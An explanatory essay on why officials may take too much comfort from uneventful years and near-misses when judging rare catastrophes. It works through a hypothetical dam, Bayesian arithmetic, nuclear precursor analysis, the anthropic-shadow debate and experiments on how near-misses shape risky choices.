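# Near-Misses, Uneventful Years and Why Officials Discount Rare Catastrophes

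## Near-misses, quiet years and tolerated anomalies

A rare catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic or a reactor meltdown, is unlikely in any one year but does enormous harm when it happens. Governments have to decide how much to spend on guarding against such events, usually when nobody in office has lived through one. Officials do have an uneventful record, a run of years without the catastrophe, though perhaps with close calls and odd readings. Researchers in psychology, engineering and the study of organizations have asked for decades whether people take more comfort from such records than they should. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where officials hear forecasts of disasters that have no precedent.

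Suppose a flood minister's engineers tell her that a large dam above a city has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. She has held her post for ten years, and the dam has not failed in that time.

### The forecast and the record

The minister has two sources of belief about the dam. One is the engineers' forecast of a 2% chance of failure, which they worked out from the age of the concrete, the capacity of the spillway (the channel that carries off excess water), rainfall statistics and the history of similar dams. She is given this forecast as a statement that includes the possibility of failure. The other source is her memory of ten winters in which the dam did not fail.

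Ten years without a failure are consistent with a yearly risk of 2%, because a dam with exactly that risk would come through ten years intact about four times in five. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Brenda Mackie (2023) compares a properly made warning to fire insurance, since the fact that a house never burns does not mean the owner was wrong to insure it.

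The minister can still learn something from her ten years without a failure, though. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) uses a deck of cards to explain when outcomes are informative. Each card drawn is informative to someone who doesn't know the share of red cards in the deck, but not to someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back. The minister is between these two cases, because her 2% is the engineers' estimate and may be wrong. If they had told her 50%, ten years without a failure would be reason enough to ask them to redo their calculations. The same ten years are much weaker evidence against an estimate of 2%.

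A minister who slightly lowers her estimate of the risk of failure because of the record may be reasoning well. She errs if she lowers it by more than the record supports and then chooses as if the failure were less likely than it is, which psychologists call underweighting.

### Three kinds of record

"Ten years without a failure" covers several different histories, and the minister could learn different things from each.

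In a quiet year the dam does not fail or come close to failing, and nobody reports anything strange. Such a year is weak evidence against a high failure rate, and how weak depends on why it was quiet. If little rain fell, the spillway carried no load, and the minister has learned about the weather. If the reservoir stood high for a month and the dam held without trouble, she has learned something about the dam. The year may also have been quiet because a crew cleared debris from the spillway every autumn, in which case the record partly reflects the crew's work. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from an American association of workplace-health professionals, likens people who take precautions and have never had a serious accident to people who snap their fingers to keep elephants away in a place without elephants. After ten quiet years, spending on maintenance can look just as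 pointless, and the minister cannot tell from the quiet years alone whether there was any danger for it to prevent.

A near-miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. Suppose that in the sixth year a storm filled the reservoir, a spillway gate jammed, and the water rose to within a few inches of the crest before the rain moved off. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes such an event as an almost complete progression towards an accident, which one more event would have completed. In this example, the missing event was another hour of rain. Robin Dillon, in *Close encounters*, emphasises expectation and luck, in that a person has a non-trivial expectation of disaster and escapes it by chance, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city.

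The minister can learn a good deal from the sixth year, because she has now seen most of the path to a failure and can ask her engineers how likely the last step was. Whether the storm is bad news depends on what they had assumed. If their 2% already allowed for a jammed gate and a high reservoir about once a decade, the storm was roughly what they expected. If they had assumed that combination would occur once in two hundred years, they should suspect that 2% is too low. She can't tell which is true just from knowing that the dam held. People can take its survival as a sign of strength or of weakness, which is why Dillon distinguishes resilient from vulnerable near-misses.

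A tolerated anomaly is less dramatic than a near-miss, needs no storm or other frightening event, and can last much longer. In the third year an inspector finds water seeping from the foot of the dam, where the design allows for none. The dam stands, the seepage appears in report after report, and by the eighth year the staff are used to it. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh, writing on near-misses in safety management, cite a NASA definition that fits the seepage: an anomaly, meaning a condition outside the normal range, that signals the potential for more severe consequences. The National Academy of Engineering would class the seepage as a "precursor", an event in the chain that leads to an accident, and treats a near-miss as a particularly severe precursor.

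The minister could learn from the seepage that the dam does not behave as its designers expected. That matters for the forecast, because the engineers calculated their 2% for the dam as designed. Five more years of harmless seepage are some evidence that it is not about to bring the dam down, but they do not show where the water comes from or what it would do under a load the dam has not yet carried. The department's staff have grown more at ease with the seepage, but their ease is not evidence about the dam. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization comes to accept such a departure from its own standard.

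### What a near-miss is not

A false alarm is a warning that an event is coming, followed by no event. It seems better to use "false alarm" to judge a warning and "near-miss" to describe how close an event came, so that one storm can be both. Mackie instead defines a near-miss as having no warning, which would exclude Dillon's weakening hurricane, because forecasters do warn cities about hurricanes. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina. To a family driving home it was a false alarm, but a map of the storm's possible tracks might have shown them that it was also a near-miss. If a faulty gauge had led engineers to order an evacuation below the minister's dam under a clear sky, that would have been a false alarm but not a near-miss. The distinction matters because a false alarm is evidence about the people and instruments that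 give warnings, while a near-miss is evidence about the danger. Mackie notes that members of the public sometimes find it difficult to tell the two apart.

Researchers agree less on whether a disaster that somebody prevented counts as a near-miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, restrict the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute heroic rescues. Other fields define it more broadly. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts errors that did no harm because of "chance, prevention, or mitigation". van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026), in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, include attacks that an alert employee or a working safeguard stopped, and note that the European Union's cybersecurity directive also covers events that somebody prevented.

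The narrower use suits the minister's problem better. If the operators had freed the jammed gate by a procedure they practise every spring, she would have some reason to expect the procedure to work again, which she doesn't have if the rain merely stopped. Real cases are often mixed. Van Steen and colleagues class the 2016 attempt to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank as a near-miss through human action. An employee of Deutsche Bank queried a payment order in which "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation", which prevented further losses of roughly $850 million to $870 million. The employee deserves credit for noticing the error, but it was luck that the thieves made one, and the case doesn't show whether a correctly spelled order would have been stopped.

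Gamblers use "near-miss" differently, for a loss that looks almost like a win. To avoid confusion, Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, call this a near-win and use "near-loss" for an outcome that falls just short of a penalty. The minister's storm is a near-loss in their terms. More importantly, the two kinds of near-miss differ in what people can learn from them. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, explain that a random number generator decides each spin, so two cherries and a lemon are no more informative about the next spin than any other losing combination. In contrast, a basketball player whose free throw nearly goes in has something to correct. A dam is more like the free throw, because the gate that jammed in the sixth year will still be faulty in the next storm unless somebody repairs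 it.

### Two neighbouring errors

Discounting a risk because of its record is easy to confuse with two other mistakes. One is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. In a scenario from *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* that resembles the minister's own work, a dam manager must choose between holding excess water and releasing it, without knowing whether heavy rain will follow. Suppose heavy rain is likely and a flood would do far more harm than a water shortage. Holding the water would then be a bad decision, but the manager would look shrewd if the rain stayed away and reckless only if it came, even though he made the same decision with the same information.

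Baron and Hershey accept results as fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A collapsed dam, for example, is some reason to suspect that somebody ignored a bad report. Outcome bias appears when the judge has all the information the decision-maker had and still rates the decision lower because it turned out badly, or higher because it turned out well. Baron and Hershey also remark that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that ended well, so a lucky bad decision tends to escape examination.

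Outcome bias affects how people judge a past decision, whereas discounting affects how they estimate a future danger. The minister could think her predecessor was foolish to postpone repairs and still believe, after ten safe years, that the dam is stronger than the engineers claim. She could also accept the 2% estimate and still praise her predecessor because nothing went wrong. In practice the two probably reinforce each other, since a minister who is praised for postponing a repair has a reason to postpone it again.

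The other mistake is probability neglect. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, uses the term for a tendency, strongest when emotions run high, to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. A minister who keeps picturing the drowned city might demand the same emergency spending whether her engineers put the risk at 2% or 0.02%. Sunstein adds that neglect can also lead people to treat a real risk as though it did not exist. From outside, that looks very much like discounting, but in probability neglect the likelihood has little effect on the decision. A minister who discounts because of the record does have a likelihood in mind, at least roughly, and the safe years have lowered it. Her error is closer to the availability heuristic, which Sunstein also describes, by which people judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind.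 He cites homeowners on flood plains, who are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood.

Inaction by itself is not evidence of any of these errors. Suppose a failure would cost 5 billion dollars and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 100 million dollars a year, so a minister who refuses a repair costing 300 million dollars a year may have fully believed her engineers' estimate. (If the failure would also kill thousands of people, the calculation changes and the argument is about how to value lives.) To show that she discounted the risk, one would need to know what probability she was acting on, or to see her treat two equal risks differently because one had a more reassuring history.

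### Why officials are a special case

Officials, like most people, judge most risks from some record of past events, but they are also responsible for events that typically happen less than once in a career. If a dam has a 2% chance of failing each year, the average wait for a failure is fifty years. An engineer who spends forty years in the flood department has about a 45% chance of never seeing it fail. For a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.5%, the chance of never seeing one is about 82%.

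Ministers stay in a post for much less than forty years. Smart Thinking, a British policy site, reports from a database of appointments that British secretaries of state spend a little over two years in a post on average, and those who started after the 2016 Brexit referendum averaged one year and three months. Over two years the dam has about a 4% chance of failing. A minister who cancels the repairs therefore has about a 96% chance of leaving the post before the dam fails, and she can spend the money on something that voters will notice. She may do this even if she judges the risk correctly. If the dam holds and the public judges her by results, her neglect will look the same as good management.

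The invented minister's ten years in post are therefore unusually long. A more typical minister would have served for only the last two of those years and would know about the other eight from files and colleagues. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial appointments, resignations, reshuffles* notes that every new minister has to get up to speed with an unfamiliar brief. The minister's colleagues may be new as well. The Institute's *Whitehall Monitor 2025* (2025) reports "excessive staff turnover in many areas" of the British civil service, and its *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) found that longstanding workforce problems had continued. Other countries may keep their staff longer. Where they do not, the people who watched the water climb towards the crest in the sixth year may have left by the tenth, and the remaining record of that night may be a line in an annual report stating that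 the dam performed adequately.

Officials have an advantage over private citizens because they can ask for other people's records. If a ministry's engineers put the yearly risk of failure at 2% for each of its 500 similar dams, it would expect about ten failures a year and would soon find out whether the estimate was accurate. Officials can check estimates for house fires and road deaths in the same way. Estimates for a reactor meltdown or a severe pandemic are much harder to check because comparable cases are few and old, so officials have little besides a single history in which the event has not yet occurred.

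## What a record without disaster can show about a rare risk

Arithmetic can help determine how far the dam's ten years without a failure should lower the engineers' risk estimate of 2% a year. If that estimate is right and each year's risk is independent of the others, the dam had about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of lasting ten years without a failure. Suppose a second team of engineers puts the risk at only 0.1% a year, and the minister thinks the two teams are equally likely to be right. On the second team's figure, the chance was about 99% (0.999¹⁰). To apply Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, she multiplies her confidence in each team by the chance of a ten-year record without failure on that team's figure, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Her confidence in the 2% figure falls from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.99), or about 45%. Her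 estimate of next year's risk, averaged over the two teams and weighted by her confidence in each, falls from 1.05% to 0.96%.

That is a small reduction, and more years would lower her confidence slowly. She would need about 114 years without a failure before her confidence in the 2% figure dropped to 10%. If the first team had put the risk at 50%, the same ten years would have taken her from even odds to about 1,000 to 1 against their estimate.

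### Estimates with no forecast to start from

Sometimes there are no engineers to consult, and the clean record is nearly all the evidence. Surgeons are in this position when a new operation has gone well in every patient so far. One approach is to work out how high the risk could be before the record became surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a probability below 5%. For a dam with ten quiet years, they solve (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, where p is the yearly risk, and get about 26%. A dam with a higher yearly risk would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the decade, so 26% is the 95% upper bound.

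Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three, a shortcut from the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. For ten years it gives 30%, which is a little too high. By this rule, the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger were consistent with a risk as high as one in eight per flight. The minister would need about 150 quiet years to rule out an annual risk of 2%.

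An upper bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well. The oldest method for making a best guess instead is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened k times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) in the next trial. With no failures in ten years, that is 1/12, or 8.3%. Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every value of the risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is an odd assumption for a dam, since it gives a new one a 50% chance of failing in its first year.

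Other starting points that statisticians also regard as neutral give different estimates. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high risks, gives 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to put real knowledge into the starting point, and the minister has some, because her engineers have studied the dam. A convenient way to include their forecast is to treat it as an earlier record. If they are unsure of their 2% figure, it might count as one failure in 50 years, and ten more years without a failure would lower the estimate to 1/60, about 1.7%. If they are confident in it, it might count as ten failures in 500 years, and the same ten years would lower the estimate only to 10/510, or 1.96%.

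Upper bounds can mislead officials who use them to compare or add up risks, even though planning on them may seem safer. On this question, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A dam that has stood for a single year has a 95% upper bound of 95% on its annual chance of failure, so a minister who ranked her dams by this bound would put the newest one first for funding. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose ten dams have each stood for ten years. If the minister assigned each its upper bound of 26%, she would expect between two and three failures next year, after a hundred dam-years with none. Pooling the records gives a bound of about 3% per dam, provided the dams are alike.

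### What one near-miss should do to the estimate

So far the minister has used only the fact that the dam did not fail. She usually knows more than that, and the extra information can raise her estimate as well as lower it.

The engineers understand another of her dams less well. It will fail only if a severe storm comes and the barrier (the spillway, its gates and the people who run them) then fails. If h is the yearly chance of a severe storm and b is the chance that the barrier fails in such a storm, the yearly risk of losing the dam is h × b.

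The minister is unsure of both numbers. Her belief about storms is the distribution Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10%, as if she had seen one storm in ten years. Her belief about the barrier is Beta(1, 1), in which every value of b is equally likely. Its average is 50%, as if she had seen one failure in two tests. As long as she learns about storms and the barrier separately, she can multiply the averages, so her initial estimate of the risk is 10% × 50%, or 5%.

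Then a severe storm arrives and the barrier holds. She now has two storms in eleven years, which raises her average for h to 18.2%. She also has one barrier failure in three tests, which lowers her average for b to 33.3%. The product of the two averages is about 6.1%, so on balance the near-miss should worry her.

Other ministers could go through the same storm and rightly reach different estimates of the risk. One who already knew from long testing that the barrier fails half the time would learn only that storms are more common than she thought, so her estimate should rise to 9.1%. Another might already know from two centuries of rainfall records that severe storms come once in ten years. She would learn only that a previously untested barrier had held, and her estimate should fall to 3.3%.

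| What the minister is unsure of | What happens in the year | Chance of a storm (h) | Chance the barrier fails (b) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Before the year begins | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | No severe storm | 9.1% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Both | Storm, barrier holds | 18.2% | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| Storms only | Storm, barrier holds | 18.2% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Barrier only | Storm, barrier holds | 10% | 33.3% | 3.3% |

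An official who feels safer or less safe after a near-miss has not necessarily made a mistake. To show an error, a researcher has to know what the person was unsure of beforehand, or give people the probabilities so that they learn nothing new about the risk from the near-miss.

What stopped the disaster also matters, because a near-miss shouldn't reassure anyone if the barrier failed and only luck saved the dam. In the sixth-year storm at the minister's first dam, the gate jammed and the rain happened to move off. If that happened here, her average for b would rise to two failures in three, and the yearly chance of a storm that the barrier cannot handle would rise from 5% to about 12%. Only a change in the weather could then save the dam in such a storm.

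A run of near-misses is harder to interpret than a single one. If a severe storm came every year and the barrier always held, the minister's estimate would rise to about 6.3% after the second year and then start to fall. After ten such years it would be 4.6%, because she would think severe storms very common but the barrier fairly reliable. After ten years with no severe storm, it would be 2.5%. An official can therefore justify worrying less as near-misses accumulate, but only if each storm really tested the barrier and none weakened it.

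A successor who reads in the files only that the dam did not fail last year should lower her estimate slightly, from 5% to 4.6%. If the files also mentioned the storm, she should raise it to 6.1%. Leaving the storm out of the annual report therefore mildly reassures a reader who should have been warned, even if she reads carefully and does the arithmetic correctly.

### Precursor analysis

The minister's figures for storms and barriers are invented, but nuclear regulators try to estimate such figures from real near-misses, a method they call precursor analysis. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The program's main purpose was, and still is, to judge the combined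 risk from all American reactors over a period.

The staff start from the event reports that plants must file. In 2024 there were 165, and a first screening removed 141. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out what happens to the rest. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what went wrong. If equipment was out of order but the plant didn't need it, they calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some disturbances. The program classes it as "important" from one in 10,000 and "significant" from one in 1,000.

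On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Winds stayed above 80 miles per hour for more than 20 minutes and damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied the safety equipment. Storm debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. Both generators kept running until outside power returned, about 25 hours after the plant lost it. NRC inspectors found that nearly all the equipment had responded as it should, and they recorded no violation that was more than minor.

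Hunter (2021), in *Final ASP Analysis*, calculated the probability of core damage given the storm and the loss of power, allowing for the chance that equipment that worked could have failed. Across all sequences of failures, the probability was 8×10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250. In the most likely sequence, which made up about 35% of that total, both generators stop, two cooling systems that do not need them also fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes.

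In the minister's terms, this estimates b for one storm. It is much larger than the risk in an ordinary year because the storm has already happened. Such estimates let a regulator with few or no meltdowns to count learn from the events that might have led to one.

The figure depends heavily on the model behind it. Duane Arnold kept portable backup pumps and generators, known in the industry as FLEX equipment, and the probability would have been about ten times higher if the analysis had not counted them. Analysts had no settled reliability figures for this equipment. Hunter assumed that it fails three times as often as permanently installed equipment, although a review of early industry data had found that portable pumps fail to start at least eight times as often. He lists the multiplier as a key uncertainty. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*,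 the preliminary estimate was one in 1,000, which is the threshold for a significant precursor. The final figure was just under it. That small difference determined how the event was classified, but the assumptions are too loose for it to reveal much about the storm.

The estimates can be even less certain when the damage is unfamiliar. In February 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found during an inspection that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a layer of stainless-steel cladding still held back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined this with two faults in the emergency cooling systems and put the added probability of core damage at 6×10⁻³, about one in 170. The analysts relied on experts' judgements of how the cavity had grown, and they could not calculate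 a proper uncertainty range. When they varied a single assumption, about how easily debris would block a drain, the estimate ranged from about one in 200 to nearly one in ten.

Precursor analysis also has trouble with failures that nobody has thought to model. In the standard model before the discovery, a large break in the reactor's cooling circuit had a probability of five in a million per year. For the year in which Davis-Besse ran with its corroded head, analysts revised this to three in a hundred, 6,000 times higher. The old figure was for a plant in normal condition, much as the minister's 2% is for the dam as designed.

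The method is still useful, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can separate a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event, which a count of near-misses cannot do. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. That low count is weak evidence that reactors have become safer, because two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and the total risk shows no significant trend. Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's safety efforts are working. That seems a little generous, since when two events carry most of the risk, a ten-year trend test could easily miss even a substantial change in the underlying danger.

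### When the system has changed

The arithmetic so far assumes that the dam has not changed in ten years. If the ministry replaced the spillway gates at the end of the eighth year, only the last two years show how the new gates perform. Two uneventful years would lower the minister's confidence in the 2% figure from 50% to 49%, and the upper bound from the record alone would be 78%.

Gradual decay is more dangerous because no date in the file marks the change. Suppose the yearly risk began at 0.5% and rose by half a percentage point each year, to 5% in the tenth. The chance of getting through those ten years without a failure is about 76%, compared with 82% if the risk had been a steady 2%. A minister who thought the rising and steady risks equally likely at the start should therefore still think them almost equally likely after ten years without a failure. But next year's risk is 2% if the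 risk is steady and 5.5% if it is rising. She needs an inspection to find out which is true, and waiting for more quiet years is a poor substitute.

The operator of Davis-Besse concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had most probably leaked for six to eight years before anyone noticed. No accident happened in that time, so anyone who counted each year as a successful test of the vessel head would have grown more confident in it while the steel was getting thinner.

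Past years without a disaster are also weak evidence when people keep replacing the system in question, which is one reason a quiet past has limited bearing on forecasts of AI catastrophe. Those years aren't always worthless, since new designs often share parts, operators and weaknesses with old ones. But anyone who relies on them has to argue separately that the old and new systems are alike, because the number of uneventful years doesn't show that.

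### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The historical record also cannot include a catastrophe that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from the past will therefore underestimate it.

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the problem with a supervolcano. Let P be the chance of an eruption in some long period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, half of all possible histories contain an eruption, but most of those have no survivors. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that share, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that the past gives no reliable estimate of the chance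 of events that nobody could survive. They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, and accept that evidence from beyond the Earth, such as surveys of asteroids, reduces the bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. He agrees that an observed frequency of one in eleven points to a much higher true chance if people take their survival for granted. But their survival is evidence for a lower chance, because frequent deadly eruptions would probably have killed everyone long ago. In his analysis the two effects cancel exactly, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true chance.

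Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. With Q kept at 10%, survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times more likely if the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven than if it is one in two. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is one in two. Together, the evidence favours one in eleven by about 72 to 1. The ratio is the same when a coin lands heads once in eleven tosses and nobody's survival depends on the result.

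Thomas answers the worry that survivors could only have seen a record without disaster by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and is in no danger from its eruptions. Unlike Jack, an Earthling, she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But the two know the same facts about Earth's past, and Thomas sees no reason why merely knowing "I am Jack" should change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate, so Jack can rely on the record if Jill can.

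His argument assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome. He expects others to dispute this, and philosophers who work on reasoning from one's own existence disagree about it. If he is wrong, Jill's reasoning needs a correction as well as Jack's, so the problem would not come from the missing catastrophes in particular. His case seems stronger than his opponents', because the factor of 5.5 compares a known chance with the frequency that survivors should expect to find, whereas a forecaster knows the frequency and wants to work out the chance.

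In practice, the two sides can reach similar estimates. In a 2005 paper that Thomas examines, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to avoid the supposed bias, and estimated that cosmic events that destroy planets are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas's ordinary method uses the rule of three, dividing the 13.7 billion years since the big bang by three to get a minimum of roughly 4.5 billion years.

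The dispute hardly arises for most of the dangers officials plan for. A burst dam, a reactor meltdown or a severe pandemic would leave many people alive to record it, so its absence from the record needs no correction of this kind.

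## Near-misses taken as proof that a system is safe

The storm in the minister's sixth year could reasonably have raised or lowered her estimate of the dam's risk, depending on what she had been unsure of beforehand. Much of the experimental work on how people respond to near-misses comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, often with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. They argue that people tend to mistake good luck for evidence that the system is safe, and then take more risks with it.

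### A mission manager and a Mars rover

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked a group of students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a space project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Both groups gave similar ratings to the manager who had a near-miss and the manager who succeeded, and significantly different ratings to the manager whose mission failed.

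Some of this is outcome bias. Only chance separated the near-miss from the failure, so someone who judged only the decisions would have rated those two managers alike. Someone who took the result as evidence about the decisions might have rated the near-miss between a success and a failure, because something had visibly gone wrong. The participants instead treated the near-miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley see this as a lost chance to learn, for both the organization and the manager, because nobody holds the manager to account.

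In the second set of experiments, participants themselves controlled a Mars rover whose wheels might fail, and chose between a safer and a riskier course. The screens that Dillon and Tinsley published alongside the paper show that everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read a final paragraph about an earlier near-miss. In a version for students, participants entered the rover's operations day by day and knew that there would be payoffs. The people who had read about the near-miss were more inclined to choose the riskier course.

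The shared failure data gave the rover's operators little reason to revise the odds after a near-miss.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin then turned to dangers that ordinary households face, asking people whether they would buy flood insurance. *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), a news item from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that about 100 people imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. They were a mixture of MBA students and "risk-interested participants". One group heard nothing about near-misses, another heard that there had been one in the previous year, and the third heard that there had been near-misses in each of the past three seasons.

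People who knew of a near-miss were less likely to buy insurance. Some chose no insurance at all, according to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release carried by Newswise. The effect appeared among both the general public and people with a special interest in risk. The press release calls the second group experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, but the paper describes them only as people with specific interests in those subjects. The finding therefore does not establish that professional forecasters respond in the same way.

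In the second 2011 study, Dillon and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate ahead of a hurricane, and varied the stated probability that it would do damage. People who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to leave, and the effect was strong even though they had been told the probability. This suggests that near-misses do more than fill a gap in people's knowledge, because otherwise giving them the probability should have removed most of the effect. The researchers' explanation was that "people appear to mistake such good fortune as an indicator of resiliency".

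### Disasters that almost happened

By 2012, Tinsley and colleagues had made the claim more precise by proposing that the effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not occur (a resilient near-miss) underestimate the next danger and take fewer precautions, while people who see a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near-miss) take more. They found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with varying levels of real expertise with hazards.

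The minister's department could describe the storm either way in its annual report. It could write that the dam withstood its highest water level in a decade, or that one more hour of rain would have sent water over the crest. Both statements are true, but the findings of Tinsley and colleagues suggest that a reader of the first would be less likely to pay for a new gate than a reader of the second.

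The distinction makes the theory more believable, since close calls do sometimes frighten people, but it also makes the theory harder to test outside the laboratory. If a town relaxes after a hurricane misses it, a researcher can say that the residents saw a resilient near-miss. If they rush to buy shutters, the researcher can say that they saw a vulnerable one, so either result fits the theory. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the description of the event in advance and testing whether people behave as predicted, but field researchers have to find out how people understood the event before looking at what they did.

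### Felt risk and stated odds

A near-miss can influence people's decisions even when they have been told the odds. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing statistical risk, which is a calculated probability, from felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems. In the rover experiments, a near-miss led people towards the riskier choice by lowering the felt risk, but it did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

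Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were simply applying Bayes's theorem, as the minister did when she compared her two teams of engineers. If that were the full explanation, participants should have lowered their estimate of the probability and chosen accordingly. The results suggest that they felt less danger without a matching change in their estimate. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people sense risk by association, so that a situation that ended well before feels safer now, but estimate probabilities by following rules.

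If they are right, the minister could accurately quote her engineers' 2% and still feel, after watching the dam hold, that the repairs can wait. One would have to look at what officials are willing to spend to detect the problem, because asking them how likely a catastrophe is would not reveal it.

In a later paper, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the source of the feeling. They gave one group no information about an earlier hurricane, told a second about a near-miss that had done no harm, and gave a third an account of the near-miss that included some conspicuous bad news. People who heard about the harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups.

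The researchers also measured each person's willingness to take risks and general optimism. Willingness to take risks was stable across the groups, so the near-miss did not seem to have made people bolder in general. Optimism varied with the kind of near-miss and statistically mediated the effect, meaning that the information appeared to change decisions partly by changing how optimistic people felt. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because an experimenter can choose who hears about a near-miss but cannot directly set how optimistic they feel. Something else, such as a belief that the house is sturdy, might have raised people's optimism and also made them less inclined to protect themselves.

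Samuel Kirshner's *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021) instead attributes the risky choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something goes wrong in general and too much to the details of the case at hand. He ran four studies on whether people do this more when they think concretely than when they think abstractly. The two accounts are compatible, since a vivid memory of the dam holding could lead the minister to overlook the general failure rate and also make her hopeful. But they would call for different remedies. Reminding her of the record of similar dams might help with base-rate neglect, while it would do less to change a feeling that had persisted after she was told the accurate odds.

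### When the reassurance is a mistake

Near-misses can rightly reassure people, which makes the flood-insurance study hard to interpret. If a buyer is as unsure about hurricanes and her new house as the minister was about storms and her second dam, three seasons of near-misses should raise her estimate of the yearly risk from 5% to about 6.2%. But if she knows that hurricanes come once in ten years and is unsure only how likely one is to flood the house, the same three seasons should lower her estimate to 2%, and she could sensibly buy less insurance.

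The rover and evacuation studies are better evidence of a mistake, because the researchers told participants the probability. Participants might have distrusted the figure, but even strong distrust would not justify a large change in their estimate. Suppose a student saw a 30% chance of wheel failure and treated it as if it rested on only ten earlier drives, three of which had ended in failure. One more safe drive should lower the estimate to 3/11, or about 27%. That change is too small to turn a refusal into a decision to drive, unless the student was already close to indifferent.

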